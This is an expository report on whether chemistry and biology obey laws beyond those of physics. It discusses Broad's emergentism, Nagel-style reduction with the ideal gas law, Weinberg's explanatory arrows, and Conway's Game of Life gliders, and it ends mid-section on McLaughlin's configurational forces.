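# Whether chemistry and biology follow different rules from the particles they are made of

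## What it would mean for the rules to differ

Cells consist of molecules, molecules of atoms, and atoms of electrons and nuclei, whose behaviour physicists describe with quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Chemists and biologists nevertheless have their own laws about acids, enzymes, heredity and populations, and they found many of these before anyone knew that atoms had parts. Some philosophers of science hold that chemistry and biology are the laws of physics at work in larger and more complex arrangements, a view usually called *reduction*. Others hold that something new enters as things grow complex, a view usually called *emergence*.

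The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave a still useful version of the question in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad asked whether the differences between "merely physical, chemical, and vital behaviour" are "ultimate and irreducible", where "vital" means characteristic of living things. Gold and silver behave quite differently in nitric acid, as do a cat and an oyster near a mouse. The question is whether the number and arrangement of the parts explain such differences, or whether the differences cannot be explained further. Broad did not expect to answer it conclusively, but wanted to state the alternatives clearly enough that people who knew the chemistry and the biology would know what they were arguing about.

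In this report, the *basic laws* are those that govern the smallest parts under consideration. For chemistry and biology, these are mainly quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. A *higher-level law* is a regularity about wholes, such as gases, molecules, cells or populations, described in terms that do not apply to their smallest parts.

### Three claims that sound alike

In *Varieties of Emergence*, a paper for a 2002 workshop, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) remarked that the other contributions split about evenly between two quite different concepts, both called "emergence". The phrase "different rules" is also ambiguous and can express at least three claims.

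The mildest way for the rules to differ is that wholes need a *new description*. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergent properties by this kind of novelty. A piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not, and graphite is soft and black while diamond is hard and transparent, though both are carbon. In this sense chemistry plainly has rules of its own, but the standard is easy to meet. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a circle. No point on it has a shape, yet its shape follows from the fact that all the points are the same distance from a centre. Chalmers adds that file cabinets and decks of cards would have emergent properties by this standard. A reductionist can accept that wholes need new descriptions and remain a reductionist.

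A bolder claim is that there are *underivable laws*, regularities about wholes that even a perfect mathematician could not derive from the basic laws. On this view, someone who knew every particle in a beaker, how they were all arranged, and all of quantum mechanics would still have to mix the chemicals to find out what happened. Broad thought this a serious possibility for chemistry and for life.

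The boldest claim is that parts behave differently because of the whole they belong to. An electron in a living cell would then move differently from how quantum mechanics predicts for an electron surrounded by exactly the same particles, and being in a living cell would be the cause.

If the particles in a cell did not follow the basic laws, nobody could derive the cell's behaviour from those laws. The converse is less obvious, but it also seems to hold for behaviour. Chalmers argues that if the laws and starting conditions of the parts are not enough to deduce what the whole does, they are presumably not enough to deduce everything the parts do either. When a cat goes left, its atoms go left too, so if the basic laws applied to those atoms do not have the cat going left, they are wrong about the atoms or at least leave their movements open. Most of what chemists and biologists want to explain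 is behaviour of this sort, such as what dissolves, what divides and what eats what, so anyone who calls it underivable in principle is also making a claim about particles. The exception would be a quality of the whole that makes no difference to where anything moves.

Ordinary matter, from molecules to brains, obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory. This rules out a fourth reading, in which chemistry and particle physics need different theories because they deal with different sizes, as physicists use general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for the atom. The physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that each stage of complexity needs new laws, warned readers against taking his argument that way. The dispute is about what the same laws determine once there are many particles.

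### A glider in the Game of Life

It helps to have a case in which all the basic laws fit into three lines. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented one, a game for a single player that Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced to the public. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each of them either live or empty. Every cell has eight neighbours, four beside it and four at its corners. Time goes in steps, and at each step all the cells change at once, as follows:

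- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours, or with one or none, dies.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

The computer scientist Russ Abbott (2007), in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, compares these rules to the fundamental laws of physics, because they determine everything that happens on the grid. Take five live cells (O) on an otherwise empty board and apply the rules four times:

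```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4

.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
```

In the first step the top cell and the left-hand cell in the row of three die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours each and survive. The empty cells just above the left-hand cell and just below the middle of the row each touch exactly three live cells, so they become live. Every later step also removes two cells and adds two. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right.

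Conway called this pattern a glider. The rules are the same everywhere on the board and nothing is in the way, so the next four steps must repeat the first four, and so on forever. This proves the law that a glider on an otherwise empty board moves one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore predict that it will be 1,000 cells along the diagonal after 4,000 steps without working through them.

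The law is not in the rules, which concern one cell and its eight neighbours. The rules contain no gliders, no directions and, strictly speaking, no motion, since cells switch on and off without moving. Only one of the glider's five original live cells is live at step 4, and by step 8 the glider contains none of them. Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* raises the natural worry that a glider is no more real than a constellation, then points out that people do not keep the same cells over time either.

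Besides the rules and the starting position, the proof does need a statement of which arrangements of live cells count as a glider. Philosophers call a statement that links a higher-level term to a lower-level one a *bridge law*. Another example links the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. The bridge law for gliders only gives the word its meaning, and every cell would behave the same without it.

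So the glider law is a new description and nothing stronger. It can be derived in a few lines, and every cell in every frame followed the neighbour-count rules. One cell of the glider dies of overcrowding at step 2 and another at step 4, each with four live neighbours. If such cells survived whenever they belonged to a glider, though four live neighbours killed a cell everywhere else, the glider would have altered parts. If instead every glider hummed, without any effect on any cell, "Gliders hum" would be an underivable law, and the cells would still follow Conway's rules exactly.

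The glider law lets a player track one position and one direction instead of the state of every cell. In *What is emergence, after all?*, the network scientist Abbas Rizi (2025) describes emergence in general as a coarse description that still predicts after most of the detail has been dropped, and lists the glider as an example. Unlike the rules, the glider law has exceptions. When two gliders meet at right angles, they may destroy each other or leave a new glider behind, and "one cell every four steps" no longer applies to either of the original gliders.

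Abbott draws a different lesson from the game, holding that some laws about its larger patterns, particularly those of computation, cannot be derived from the rules, even though the rules fix every cell. The glider law, however, can be derived from them. Conway's rules are complete because Conway made the game. Whether quantum mechanics and electromagnetism are complete for what happens in a beaker or a living cell is a factual question that studying Life cannot settle.

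### Derivable by whom?

A law is *derivable in principle* if a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could derive it from knowledge of the parts, their arrangement and the basic laws. In 1925 Broad imagined such a reasoner, a "mathematical archangel" who could also see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is derivable, the archangel could work out the properties of silver chloride without ever having observed a sample; otherwise it would have to observe one, as chemists do.

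*Derivable in practice* is a much stronger condition. In Life, a starting pattern of five cells called the R pentomino grows into a spread of changing debris. When Gardner first wrote about it, Conway had followed it for 460 steps and could not tell whether it would ever settle. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University then established that it settles after 1,103 steps, with six gliders moving outward. The rules had implied that outcome before anyone derived it. Nobody having yet derived some law of chemistry is therefore poor evidence that the law cannot be derived in principle.

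Chalmers separates two ways of reasoning from particles to larger things. One starts from the complete distribution of particles through space and time, like looking for gliders in a full recording of a Life game. The other starts from the laws and the initial conditions, like having only the rules and the first frame. Chalmers thinks it plausible that anyone who knew where all the atoms were could say where the molecules were, whether or not the laws of molecules follow from the laws of atoms. The second task is harder, and it is the one that matters to a dispute about laws.

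Chalmers distinguishes two concepts that had both been called emergence. A high-level phenomenon is *strongly emergent* when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". It is *weakly emergent* when those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the low-level domain. The version Chalmers published in 2006, quoted by the science and philosophy series Closer To Truth, adds to both definitions that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. Chalmers gives gliders as an example of weak emergence without strong emergence. Strong emergence from physics would mean that the list of fundamental laws is incomplete, whereas weak emergence requires no new laws, however surprising the pattern. Chalmers believes that there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and sees fairly good reasons to think that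 chemistry and biology offer none.

Chalmers's definition of weak emergence depends on who finds a phenomenon unexpected. In an earlier note that the paper reprints, Chalmers calls emergence a psychological property for this reason. Bedau wants a more objective definition, on which a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through every step, however fast the calculator. Bedau's example is the R pentomino's coming to rest. A lone glider's motion seems not to qualify, since four steps are enough to predict all the rest. The two definitions can therefore classify the same case differently. Bedau's also makes weak and strong emergence exclusive, while on Chalmers's wording a strongly emergent phenomenon will usually be weakly emergent too, because it is unexpected. It is clearer to follow Bedau on this and keep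 "weak" for patterns that do follow from the basic laws.

### Why it is not enough that the parts fix the whole

The dispute can continue even after everyone agrees that the parts determine the whole. This determination is called *supervenience*, which means that there is no difference in the whole without some difference in the parts or their arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* takes its exact definition from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Given two families of properties, A for the wholes and B for the base, A supervenes on B if, necessarily, anything with a property F from A also has some property G from B such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F. Being a glider supervenes in this way on the arrangement of live cells, because every glider has some particular arrangement and anything with that arrangement is a glider. Being a glider does not determine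 the arrangement in return, since the frames at the start and at step 1 are both gliders but have different arrangements.

Broad accepted supervenience. He wrote that the properties of silver chloride are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, meaning that the two elements in the right proportions and relations always yield a substance with those properties, and that nothing else has them. His account of living bodies allows for the same kind of determination. So Broad and a convinced reductionist would both predict that an atom-for-atom copy of a cat would behave like the cat. They would disagree about whether an archangel who had never come across a cat could have predicted that behavior.

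Supervenience does not distinguish between them because it requires only that the same arrangement of particles always gives the whole the same properties. Those properties might all follow from a few basic laws, or each might be a separate fact that does not follow from them. The humming gliders satisfy supervenience because the same cells always give the same hum. The gliders whose crowded cells survive also satisfy it, because the arrangement of cells still determines what happens next.

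Some philosophers have tried to refine the idea by asking how strong the word "necessarily" is in Kim's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts of weak emergence usually take the necessity as absolute. There could not be a board with the five cells in place and no glider, because being a glider is nothing more than having those cells in place. Accounts of strong emergence take the necessity to hold only given the laws of nature. If gliders hum only because of a humming law, the same cells would be silent in a world without it. This distinction separates Broad from the reductionist, but it brings back a question very close to the archangel's. Would a world with the same particles in the same arrangements, and with the basic laws and no others, still contain silver chloride that behaves as ours does and cells that divide?

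## The view that only the scale changes

Reductionists hold that the arrangement of particles and the basic laws together determine what happens in chemistry and biology, including the formation of silver chloride and the division of cells. The best reason to believe this is that in some cases people have derived the law of the whole from the laws of its parts. The case philosophers know best concerns a box of gas.

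### From molecules to the gas law

Philosophers mostly argue about reduction in the terms Ernest Nagel set out in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, one theory reduces another only if the laws of the second follow logically from the laws of the first. The standard examples in Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) include the derivations of Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's mechanics. These are the easy cases, because all three theories are about positions, speeds and times.

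Often the higher-level theory contains a word that the lower-level theory lacks. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat, is full of temperatures, and Newton's mechanics has none. Logic alone cannot take anyone from premises that never mention temperature to a conclusion that does. Nagel therefore required two things:

- *Connectability*: every higher-level term that the lower-level theory lacks needs a bridge law.
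- *Derivability*: given the bridge laws, the higher-level laws must follow from the lower-level ones.

Nagel's central example, according to *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018), was the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. Here P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its temperature above absolute zero and N the number of molecules. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, derives the law by treating the molecules as small spheres that obey Newton's laws and lose no energy when they bounce. For a cubic box with sides of length L, the argument runs as follows:

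1. A molecule of mass m hits the right-hand wall at speed v_x and bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mv_x.
2. Before it can hit that wall again it has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2L, which takes a time of 2L/v_x. Its average force on the wall is the momentum change divided by this time, or mv_x²/L.
3. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure, P = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/V. The angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules.
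4. No direction in the box is special, so the molecules' motion divides equally among the three directions, and ⟨v_x²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩. Hence PV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩.

So far this is all mechanics, and temperature has not come into it. The bridge law between temperature and mean kinetic energy brings it in:

(3/2)kT = ½m⟨v²⟩

It follows that m⟨v²⟩ equals 3kT, and putting this into the result of step 4 gives PV = NkT.

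The derivation also gives the typical speed of the molecules, which the gas law by itself does not. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, 3kT/m is about 267,000 square metres per second squared, and the square root of that is 517 metres per second. So from the temperature and the mass of one molecule, we can calculate that nitrogen molecules in the room typically move at about one and a half times the speed of sound.

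A single molecule has no pressure, and molecules in a large group still follow Newton's laws. If all of chemistry and biology were like this, the reductionist would be right.

### An approximate law and an unexplained bridge

One objection is that the lower-level theory rarely yields exactly the law it is supposed to. Real gases depart from PV = NkT when they are cold or dense, because their molecules attract one another and take up room. Even Nagel's easy cases have this problem. Galileo's law gives a falling stone a constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory gravity strengthens as the stone falls, so strictly speaking the two contradict each other. The difference is small, since gravity at 100 metres is only about 0.003% weaker than at the ground. Frigg adds that nobody can derive a strict universal law from a statistical theory. For example, thermodynamics rules out a gas that has spread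 through a room ever gathering again in one corner, while the statistics of molecules make this only overwhelmingly unlikely.

Kenneth Schaffner answered in 1967 that it is enough to derive a law that closely resembles the old one. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend a developed version of this answer in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), and Tešić sets it out in three steps. One first derives a special version of the lower-level theory, using assumptions about the particular case, such as perfectly elastic molecules. One then translates the result with bridge laws. Finally, one shows that the translated law is "strongly analogous" to the original, meaning that it has the same essential terms and fits the evidence at least as well. The assumptions must be stated in the lower-level theory's vocabulary, and they must not imply the higher-level law by themselves, since otherwise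 anyone could reduce any law by assuming it.

Newton's corrected version of Galileo's law of falling bodies still relates distance and time, but more accurately. The reductionist can also explain why Galileo's law is nearly right and where it fails.

The harder problem is to explain why the mean kinetic energy of molecules is temperature, and not just something that rises and falls with it. Physicists often write this link, the bridge law, as a definition, as in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021). Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues treat bridge laws as factual claims that scientists put forward, and they accept a claim that two quantities always go together as sufficient. Lorenzetti (2024), in *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction*, objects that Nagel's successors do not justify their bridge laws.

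A bare correlation is not enough to support the view that only the scale changes. Suppose that gliders in Conway's Game of Life hum. If we add the bridge law "anything with this arrangement of cells hums", it follows logically that gliders hum. This derivation meets Nagel's two conditions, but the humming is still an extra fact that Conway's rules do not explain. A derivation supports the scale view only if its bridge laws are not themselves additional laws of nature.

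There is a good reason to link the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and Tešić explains the physics. When a frictionless piston separates a dense gas of slow molecules from a thin gas of fast ones, it soon settles where the pressures balance, but it keeps jiggling because the molecules strike it unevenly. The jiggling carries energy from one side to the other until the mean kinetic energy per molecule is the same in both. Temperature is what becomes equal when two bodies stay in contact for long enough, so in a gas mean kinetic energy plays the role of temperature. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) calls bridge laws reached in this way "mandatory, not optional", because they are the conclusions of an argument. Lorenzetti recommends the same kind of remedy. Only the constant k, which reflects the size of a degree, is a matter of convention. A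 different quantity plays the role of temperature in a solid or in radiation, so the bridge law for gases covers only gases.

### Weinberg's arrows

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg argued that this view holds for all of nature, from a box of gas to a cell, in a lecture at Cambridge printed as Weinberg (1987), *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*. He had just asked Congress to fund a particle accelerator 53 miles around, at a cost of $4.4 billion, and needed to explain in what sense particle physics was more fundamental than other sciences without insulting the people who worked in them.

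When scientists find a generalization, Weinberg observed, they ask why it is true. The answer lies partly in accidents of the particular case and partly in other generalizations. Newton's laws explain Kepler's, for instance, even though Kepler's came first and Newton used them to find the law of gravity. If we draw each such explanation as an arrow, the arrows converge, and anyone who keeps asking "Why?", like "an unpleasant child", ends up at the very small. In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, Weinberg traced one chain of explanations through biology. Darwin and Wallace explained adaptation by heredity and natural selection, later biologists explained heredity by genes and mutations, and Crick and Watson explained the genetic mechanism by the structure of DNA. A large enough computer could in turn calculate that structure from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of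 quantum mechanics.

Weinberg regarded the convergence of scientific explanations on a common source as a recent discovery. They might have led to several unconnected sources, or gone round in a circle. Lord Kelvin reportedly announced around 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover, although no physicist could then explain chemical behaviour. Weinberg guessed that Kelvin did not think explaining chemistry was part of physics. Even in the 1920s and 1930s, Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger believed that the physics of their day was inadequate for understanding life.

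None of this implies that biologists should do physics. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had called Weinberg "an uncompromising reductionist". Weinberg replied that he was a compromising one, and he did not expect particle physics to absorb the other sciences. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of output, and nobody would find turbulence or temperature by reading through it. He thought biologists probably already had all they needed from particle physics. A forecaster does better to think about cold fronts than about molecules. Weinberg's claim is that cold fronts are nevertheless the way they are because of the properties of air and water vapour, which are the way they are because of chemistry and physics. He also thought that none of the thirty-five books called *Principles of Chemistry* in the University of Texas library contained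 a principle that stood on its own.

He made an exception for historical accidents, such as the size and orbit of the Earth, which no law explains. He also distinguished this "grand" reductionism from the "petty" kind, which explains how things behave by what they are made of. A diamond, for example, is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Petty reductionism fails for protons and quarks, where it is unclear what consists of what. In chemistry and biology the two kinds go together, since the constituents are electrons and nuclei and the laws are those that govern them.

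Weinberg knew that the weak point was the word "explains", which he could not define exactly. Physicists can solve the equations for hydrogen molecules, but nobody works out the chemical behaviour of DNA that way. Weinberg's answer was that we could, with a big enough computer and enough patience. For the iron nucleus, in 1987, nobody had a method that even such a computer could follow. He was still convinced that the theory of quarks explained it "in principle", though he admitted he was not sure what that meant. So the arrows of explanation are established where people have done the work and extrapolated elsewhere. The extrapolation is reasonable, given how often the gaps have closed. Weinberg's opponents in physics did not dispute the established arrows. Anderson (2002), reviewing Weinberg's collection *Facing Up*, agreed with 99% of his opinions.

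### Levels as features of maps

Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam arranged the sciences in levels according to what their objects consist of, from particles up to societies. In *Reductionism*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) holds that levels are a feature of our descriptions and that nature has only the bottom one.

Yudkowsky describes meeting a former Navy gunner who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newtonian mechanics governs things at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that the relativistic answer would take longer to compute but would always be more accurate. The gunner had mistaken a fact about which theory is convenient for a fact about shells. Likewise, an engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 may not represent quarks, although the aeroplane is made of them. A model containing only elementary fields and forces would predict the flight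 better, if anyone could run it. It would have no entry for "wing", but someone studying it could work out where the wings were. Yudkowsky defines reductionism as the disbelief that the levels of our simplified models are "out there in the territory".

Some readers who commented on *Reductionism* objected that nobody can test a claim about a model that nobody can run. Another made the better point that something in the world must make simple models possible. Engineers can ignore the quarks in a wing and still predict lift. That is a fact about quarks in wings, and saying that levels exist only in our models does not explain it.

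Yudkowsky criticized the word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He suggested deleting "emergent" from the sentence "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" to see whether any knowledge is lost, then putting "magical" in its place to see whether any prediction changes. If not, the word is only a name for the phenomenon and doesn't explain it. He also objected that the usual definition of emergence, the rise of larger patterns from simpler interactions, fits everything above the level of single quarks.

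The word "emergent" does have some content. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, DragonGod (2017) points out that calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain implies that single neurons are not conscious, which could turn out to be false. A hive mind with conscious members would be conscious, but its consciousness would not be emergent in this sense. DragonGod compares the word to "recursive". A programmer who knows that a sorting algorithm is recursive does not yet know how it works but has a narrower search. The commenter gjm replied that this definition covers far too much. A brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons does, so weighing more than a kilogram would also be emergent.

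Both points seem right. It is informative to learn that a whole has properties its parts lack, but this doesn't explain how the parts produce the whole. Yudkowsky's complaint has less force against philosophers who define emergence by underivability, as Broad and Chalmers do. The claim that a law does not follow from quantum mechanics even in principle is definite and could turn out to be false. A comment on *Is Emergence Magic?* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky for attacking loose popular versions of the idea and not addressing its leading proponents.

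### Summarize first or last

The physicist Sean Carroll and his colleague Achyuth Parola tried to define emergence without mentioning surprise or novelty at all. In doing so they also gave a precise form to the question of why simple maps work. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, start with two theories of the same system, a detailed one and a coarse one. Each has a set of possible states and a rule for getting from the state now to the state a little later. A map, Φ, turns any detailed state into a coarse one, usually by throwing away most of the information. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if the order of work makes no difference:

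Φ(detailed rule applied to a) = coarse rule applied to Φ(a)

On the left, we let the parts evolve from state a and then summarize the result, while on the right we summarize first and then apply the higher-level law.

Applying Conway's rules to every cell for four steps and then noting where a glider is gives the same answer as noting where it is at the start and moving it one cell diagonally. Most ways of summarizing the board don't produce this agreement. For example, a glider and five cells scattered far apart have the same number of live cells, but one step later the glider still has five and the scattered cells have all died, so no rule about the number alone could be right for both. The existence of a higher-level law is therefore a special fact about the lower-level rules. Carroll and Parola allow the agreement to be approximate, and to hold only in some circumstances, as the glider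 law does until two gliders meet.

They sort the ways of passing, and one way of not quite passing, into four types:

- *Type 0, featureless.* The test holds, and nothing need be said about parts. The example is the motion of ordinary objects, which emerges from quantum mechanics when a particle's wave function stays narrow enough for its average position and momentum to follow Newton's laws closely.
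- *Type 1, local.* Each higher-level thing consists of a particular local group of smaller things. Sometimes the map is a short formula, as when we replace the whole Earth with its centre of mass to calculate its orbit, or average over molecules to get the pressure of a fluid. Sometimes it is little more than a list, as with the arrangements of cells that count as a glider.
- *Type 2, nonlocal.* The lower-level state still fixes everything, but the higher-level things have no particular place among the parts. Carroll and Parola mention mental states and treaties. Another of their examples is the jerk that a passenger feels in a lift, the rate at which acceleration changes, which depends on more than the passenger's own state at that instant.
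- *Type 3, augmented.* The higher-level theory contains new quantities that the lower-level state does not fix, and these begin to matter only in large systems.

Carroll and Parola count Types 0, 1 and 2 as weak emergence and Type 3 as roughly what people mean by strong emergence. The scale view plainly allows Types 0 and 1 and rules out Type 3. Type 2 needs more care, because Carroll and Parola let it include a possibility that no reductionist of Weinberg's sort would accept. They write the rule for a single part, such as an electron, as a sum:

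next state = effect of its own state + effect of the parts it interacts with + σ × (a further effect)

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system. It could be zero in every experiment with a few particles and become nonzero when atoms form a brain. Electrons in brains would then move differently than present physics predicts. Carroll and Parola think that everything known about quantum field theory counts against such a term, and Carroll has argued this at length elsewhere. They still class this case as weak emergence, because the state of the parts, together with the full rule, would determine what happens.

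That classification draws the line in the wrong place for the question of whether chemistry and biology follow different rules. A law that applies to electrons only when they belong to a brain is a new law, whether or not the arrangement of the parts fixes its effects. The crowded cells that survive only in gliders are a case of this, and so is Broad's silver chloride. Broad accepted supervenience, so his view is not Type 3. But if the compound's behaviour does not follow from what silver and chlorine do elsewhere, something like σ has to switch on when the two combine.

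## The view that complex wholes obey new basic laws

Some philosophers have held that particles, when they join into certain wholes, obey basic laws that could not be discovered by studying simpler arrangements. Brian McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, traced this view from John Stuart Mill in 1843 to Broad in 1925 and called its holders the British Emergentists. They agreed that everything consists of particles, and they did not appeal to souls or vital fluids. But nobody in their time could explain why sodium combines with chlorine, and they thought there might be no explanation to find.

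### Effects that do not add up

Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, began with forces. Their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, a principle he called the Composition of Causes. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Causes that cancel out still each have their full effect. When a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but the stream has still delivered all its water. The principle allows people to calculate what a new combination of forces will do without trying it.

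Chemistry seemed to Mill to work differently. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead. Chemists therefore had to find the properties of compounds by experiment. Living bodies were an even stronger case. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, but no knowledge of those substances would lead anyone to predict that a tongue can taste. Mill called laws of this sort *heteropathic*. Additive laws are called *homopathic*.

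Mill did not think that the old laws stop when new ones begin. A living body weighs exactly as much as its elements do, and its parts go on obeying mechanical and chemical laws except where the laws of life counteract them. He also expected the new laws, which he called heteropathic, to combine with one another in the ordinary additive way. He thought biologists might one day derive most of the facts of life from a few simple laws of life, although never from the laws of the ingredients alone.

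Mill's argument is weak because an effect can follow from the basic laws without being a sum of separate effects. In Conway's Game of Life, an empty cell comes to life with three live neighbours but not with one, two or four. The effect of three neighbours is not the sum of three separate effects, yet it is one of the game's basic rules. McLaughlin's example from physics is that in general relativity, the gravitational field of two bodies is not the sum of the fields each would have alone. Mill was right that heteropathic effects exist, but they are not a sign of a new basic law, for which Broad had a stricter test.

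### Broad's three explanations

Broad started from an ideal he called Pure Mechanism. There would be one kind of stuff, whose particles differ only in position and motion, and the only change would be change of position. One law would connect the particles in pairs, and one rule of composition would give the behaviour of any group from the behaviour of its pairs. Newton's theory of gravitating bodies comes very close. The physics of Broad's day fell short, since it needed both protons and electrons, and both gravity and electromagnetism. Broad was still willing to call a theory mechanistic as long as one could, in principle, deduce what a whole does from what its parts do alone and in simpler wholes.

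He then asked why things behave differently from one another, and found three possible kinds of explanation:

- *A special component.* Silver chloride behaves unlike common salt because one contains silver and the other sodium.
- *Mechanism.* The parts may be alike, and the difference comes from their arrangement together with general laws. Someone who has never seen a clock could foretell what it will do from a plan of it and the ordinary laws of springs and wheels.
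- *Emergence.* The difference again comes from the arrangement, but nobody could work out what difference the arrangement makes from laws learned elsewhere.

In living things, the special component would be an "entelechy", a directing agent that the biologist Hans Driesch believed was present in living bodies and absent from dead ones. Broad thought this possible but very unsatisfactory. Chemists had sometimes inferred an element before isolating it, but they had isolated many others, and nobody had ever isolated an entelechy. Chemists could also move a group of atoms such as CH₃ from one compound to another and watch the properties change, but nobody could move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse. It was also unclear whether entelechies were in space, which made it hard to understand how one could be part of a body. Broad was not persuaded by Driesch's case against mechanism either,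 because the smallest fragment that anyone can cut from an organism may still contain a huge number of intricate microscopic structures. He suspected that people believed in entelechies because they found mechanism incredible and had not noticed the third option.

Broad defined this view in terms of wholes made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. The characteristic properties shared by all such wholes are emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms. For example, Broad's archangel may study sodium, chlorine, sodium sulphate and silver chloride, but not common salt itself, when trying to deduce the properties of salt.

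Early critics complained that this criterion picks out nothing special. Hilbert and Sartenaer report in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that these critics saw no reason why people should be able to know the laws of colliding billiard balls, but not the laws of chemistry, without experience. Broad's own text contains an answer. Predicting a whole always takes a law of composition as well as knowledge of the parts, and people always learn that law from experience. Even when two taps run into a tank, to use Broad's example, it does not follow logically that together they will deliver the sum of what each delivers alone, since taps on the same pipe may each run more slowly when both are open. But laws of composition differ in how widely they apply. Physicists learned on simple systems how forces combine, and the same rule then worked for every other system they tried.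 Broad knew of no such rule for chemistry. As far as anyone could tell, the law that gives silver chloride its properties applied only to silver chloride. Chemists did know some partial regularities, for instance that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic, but they had found these too by comparing finished compounds.

### Laws between orders, and the smell of ammonia

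If Broad's emergent theory is true, the sciences form a hierarchy. He used the word "orders" for what later writers call levels. He called a law *intra-ordinal* if it connects properties of things of the same order, such as two features of living bodies, and *trans-ordinal* if it connects one order with the next. His example of a trans-ordinal law is that everything composed of certain chemicals in certain proportions and relations can reproduce. Not every feature of life has to depend on such a law. Broad thought that reproduction might, but that much of the beating of the heart probably followed from physics, chemistry and the structure of the body. He also thought that mass carries over unchanged from atoms to animals.

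Broad's trans-ordinal laws do the same job as Nagel's bridge laws, and McLaughlin uses this to show where Broad and Nagel disagree. Nagel's conditions allow a reduction to rest on a bridge law that nobody can explain. Broad would call that bridge law emergent and deny that any reduction had taken place. His point was not about vocabulary, as if reproduction were emergent merely because chemists have no word for it. He freely treated water and H₂O as the same thing, though people had to discover that they are.

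Broad admitted that a case of emergence would be hard to establish. Breathing is a movement, and people can predict the movements of some complicated things, such as clocks. So if breathing seems impossible to derive from the laws governing the body's parts, the reason may always be that we do not know the body's fine structure or are not good enough at mathematics. But he insisted that the idea of emergence was scientifically respectable. Scientists could use a trans-ordinal law to predict and control things like any other law, and chemistry had become a large and reliable science well before anyone had a theory of electrons. This is a good reply to the charge of superstition, but it gives no reason to think that emergent laws exist.

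Broad thought he could prove emergence in one area, the laws connecting particles with smells, colours and other such qualities. Suppose that mechanism is true of chemistry and that the archangel knows the structure of every atom. It could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the resulting ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. It could even deduce what happens in the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it when someone sniffs the gas. But it could not deduce that ammonia has a smell, let alone what the smell is like, unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it.

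The ammonia example involves two different claims. If the chemistry of ammonia is emergent, an archangel who relies on the laws of simpler wholes will be wrong, or at least undecided, about where the atoms go. If only the smell is emergent, and the smell has no effects, the archangel will be right about every atom, including those in the lips of a person who says "ammonia". Broad's argument about smell is stronger than his argument about chemistry, but only the claim about chemistry, if true, would give chemists different rules for how matter behaves.

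### Forces that only some structures exert

Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, suspects a damaging incoherence in the claim that a thing's parts completely fix its properties but that nobody, even in theory, can deduce those properties from the parts. McLaughlin thinks the British Emergentists' view is coherent, and he defends its coherence by translating it into physics. In his version, some forces arise only when particles form certain structures, and no pair of particles ever exerts them. He calls these *configurational forces*. They must be fundamental, so van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between molecules, do not qualify, because they are electromagnetic in origin.

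Newton's mechanics has room for such forces. For any particle in a structure, one could write:

mass × acceleration = sum of the forces from pairs + configurational force

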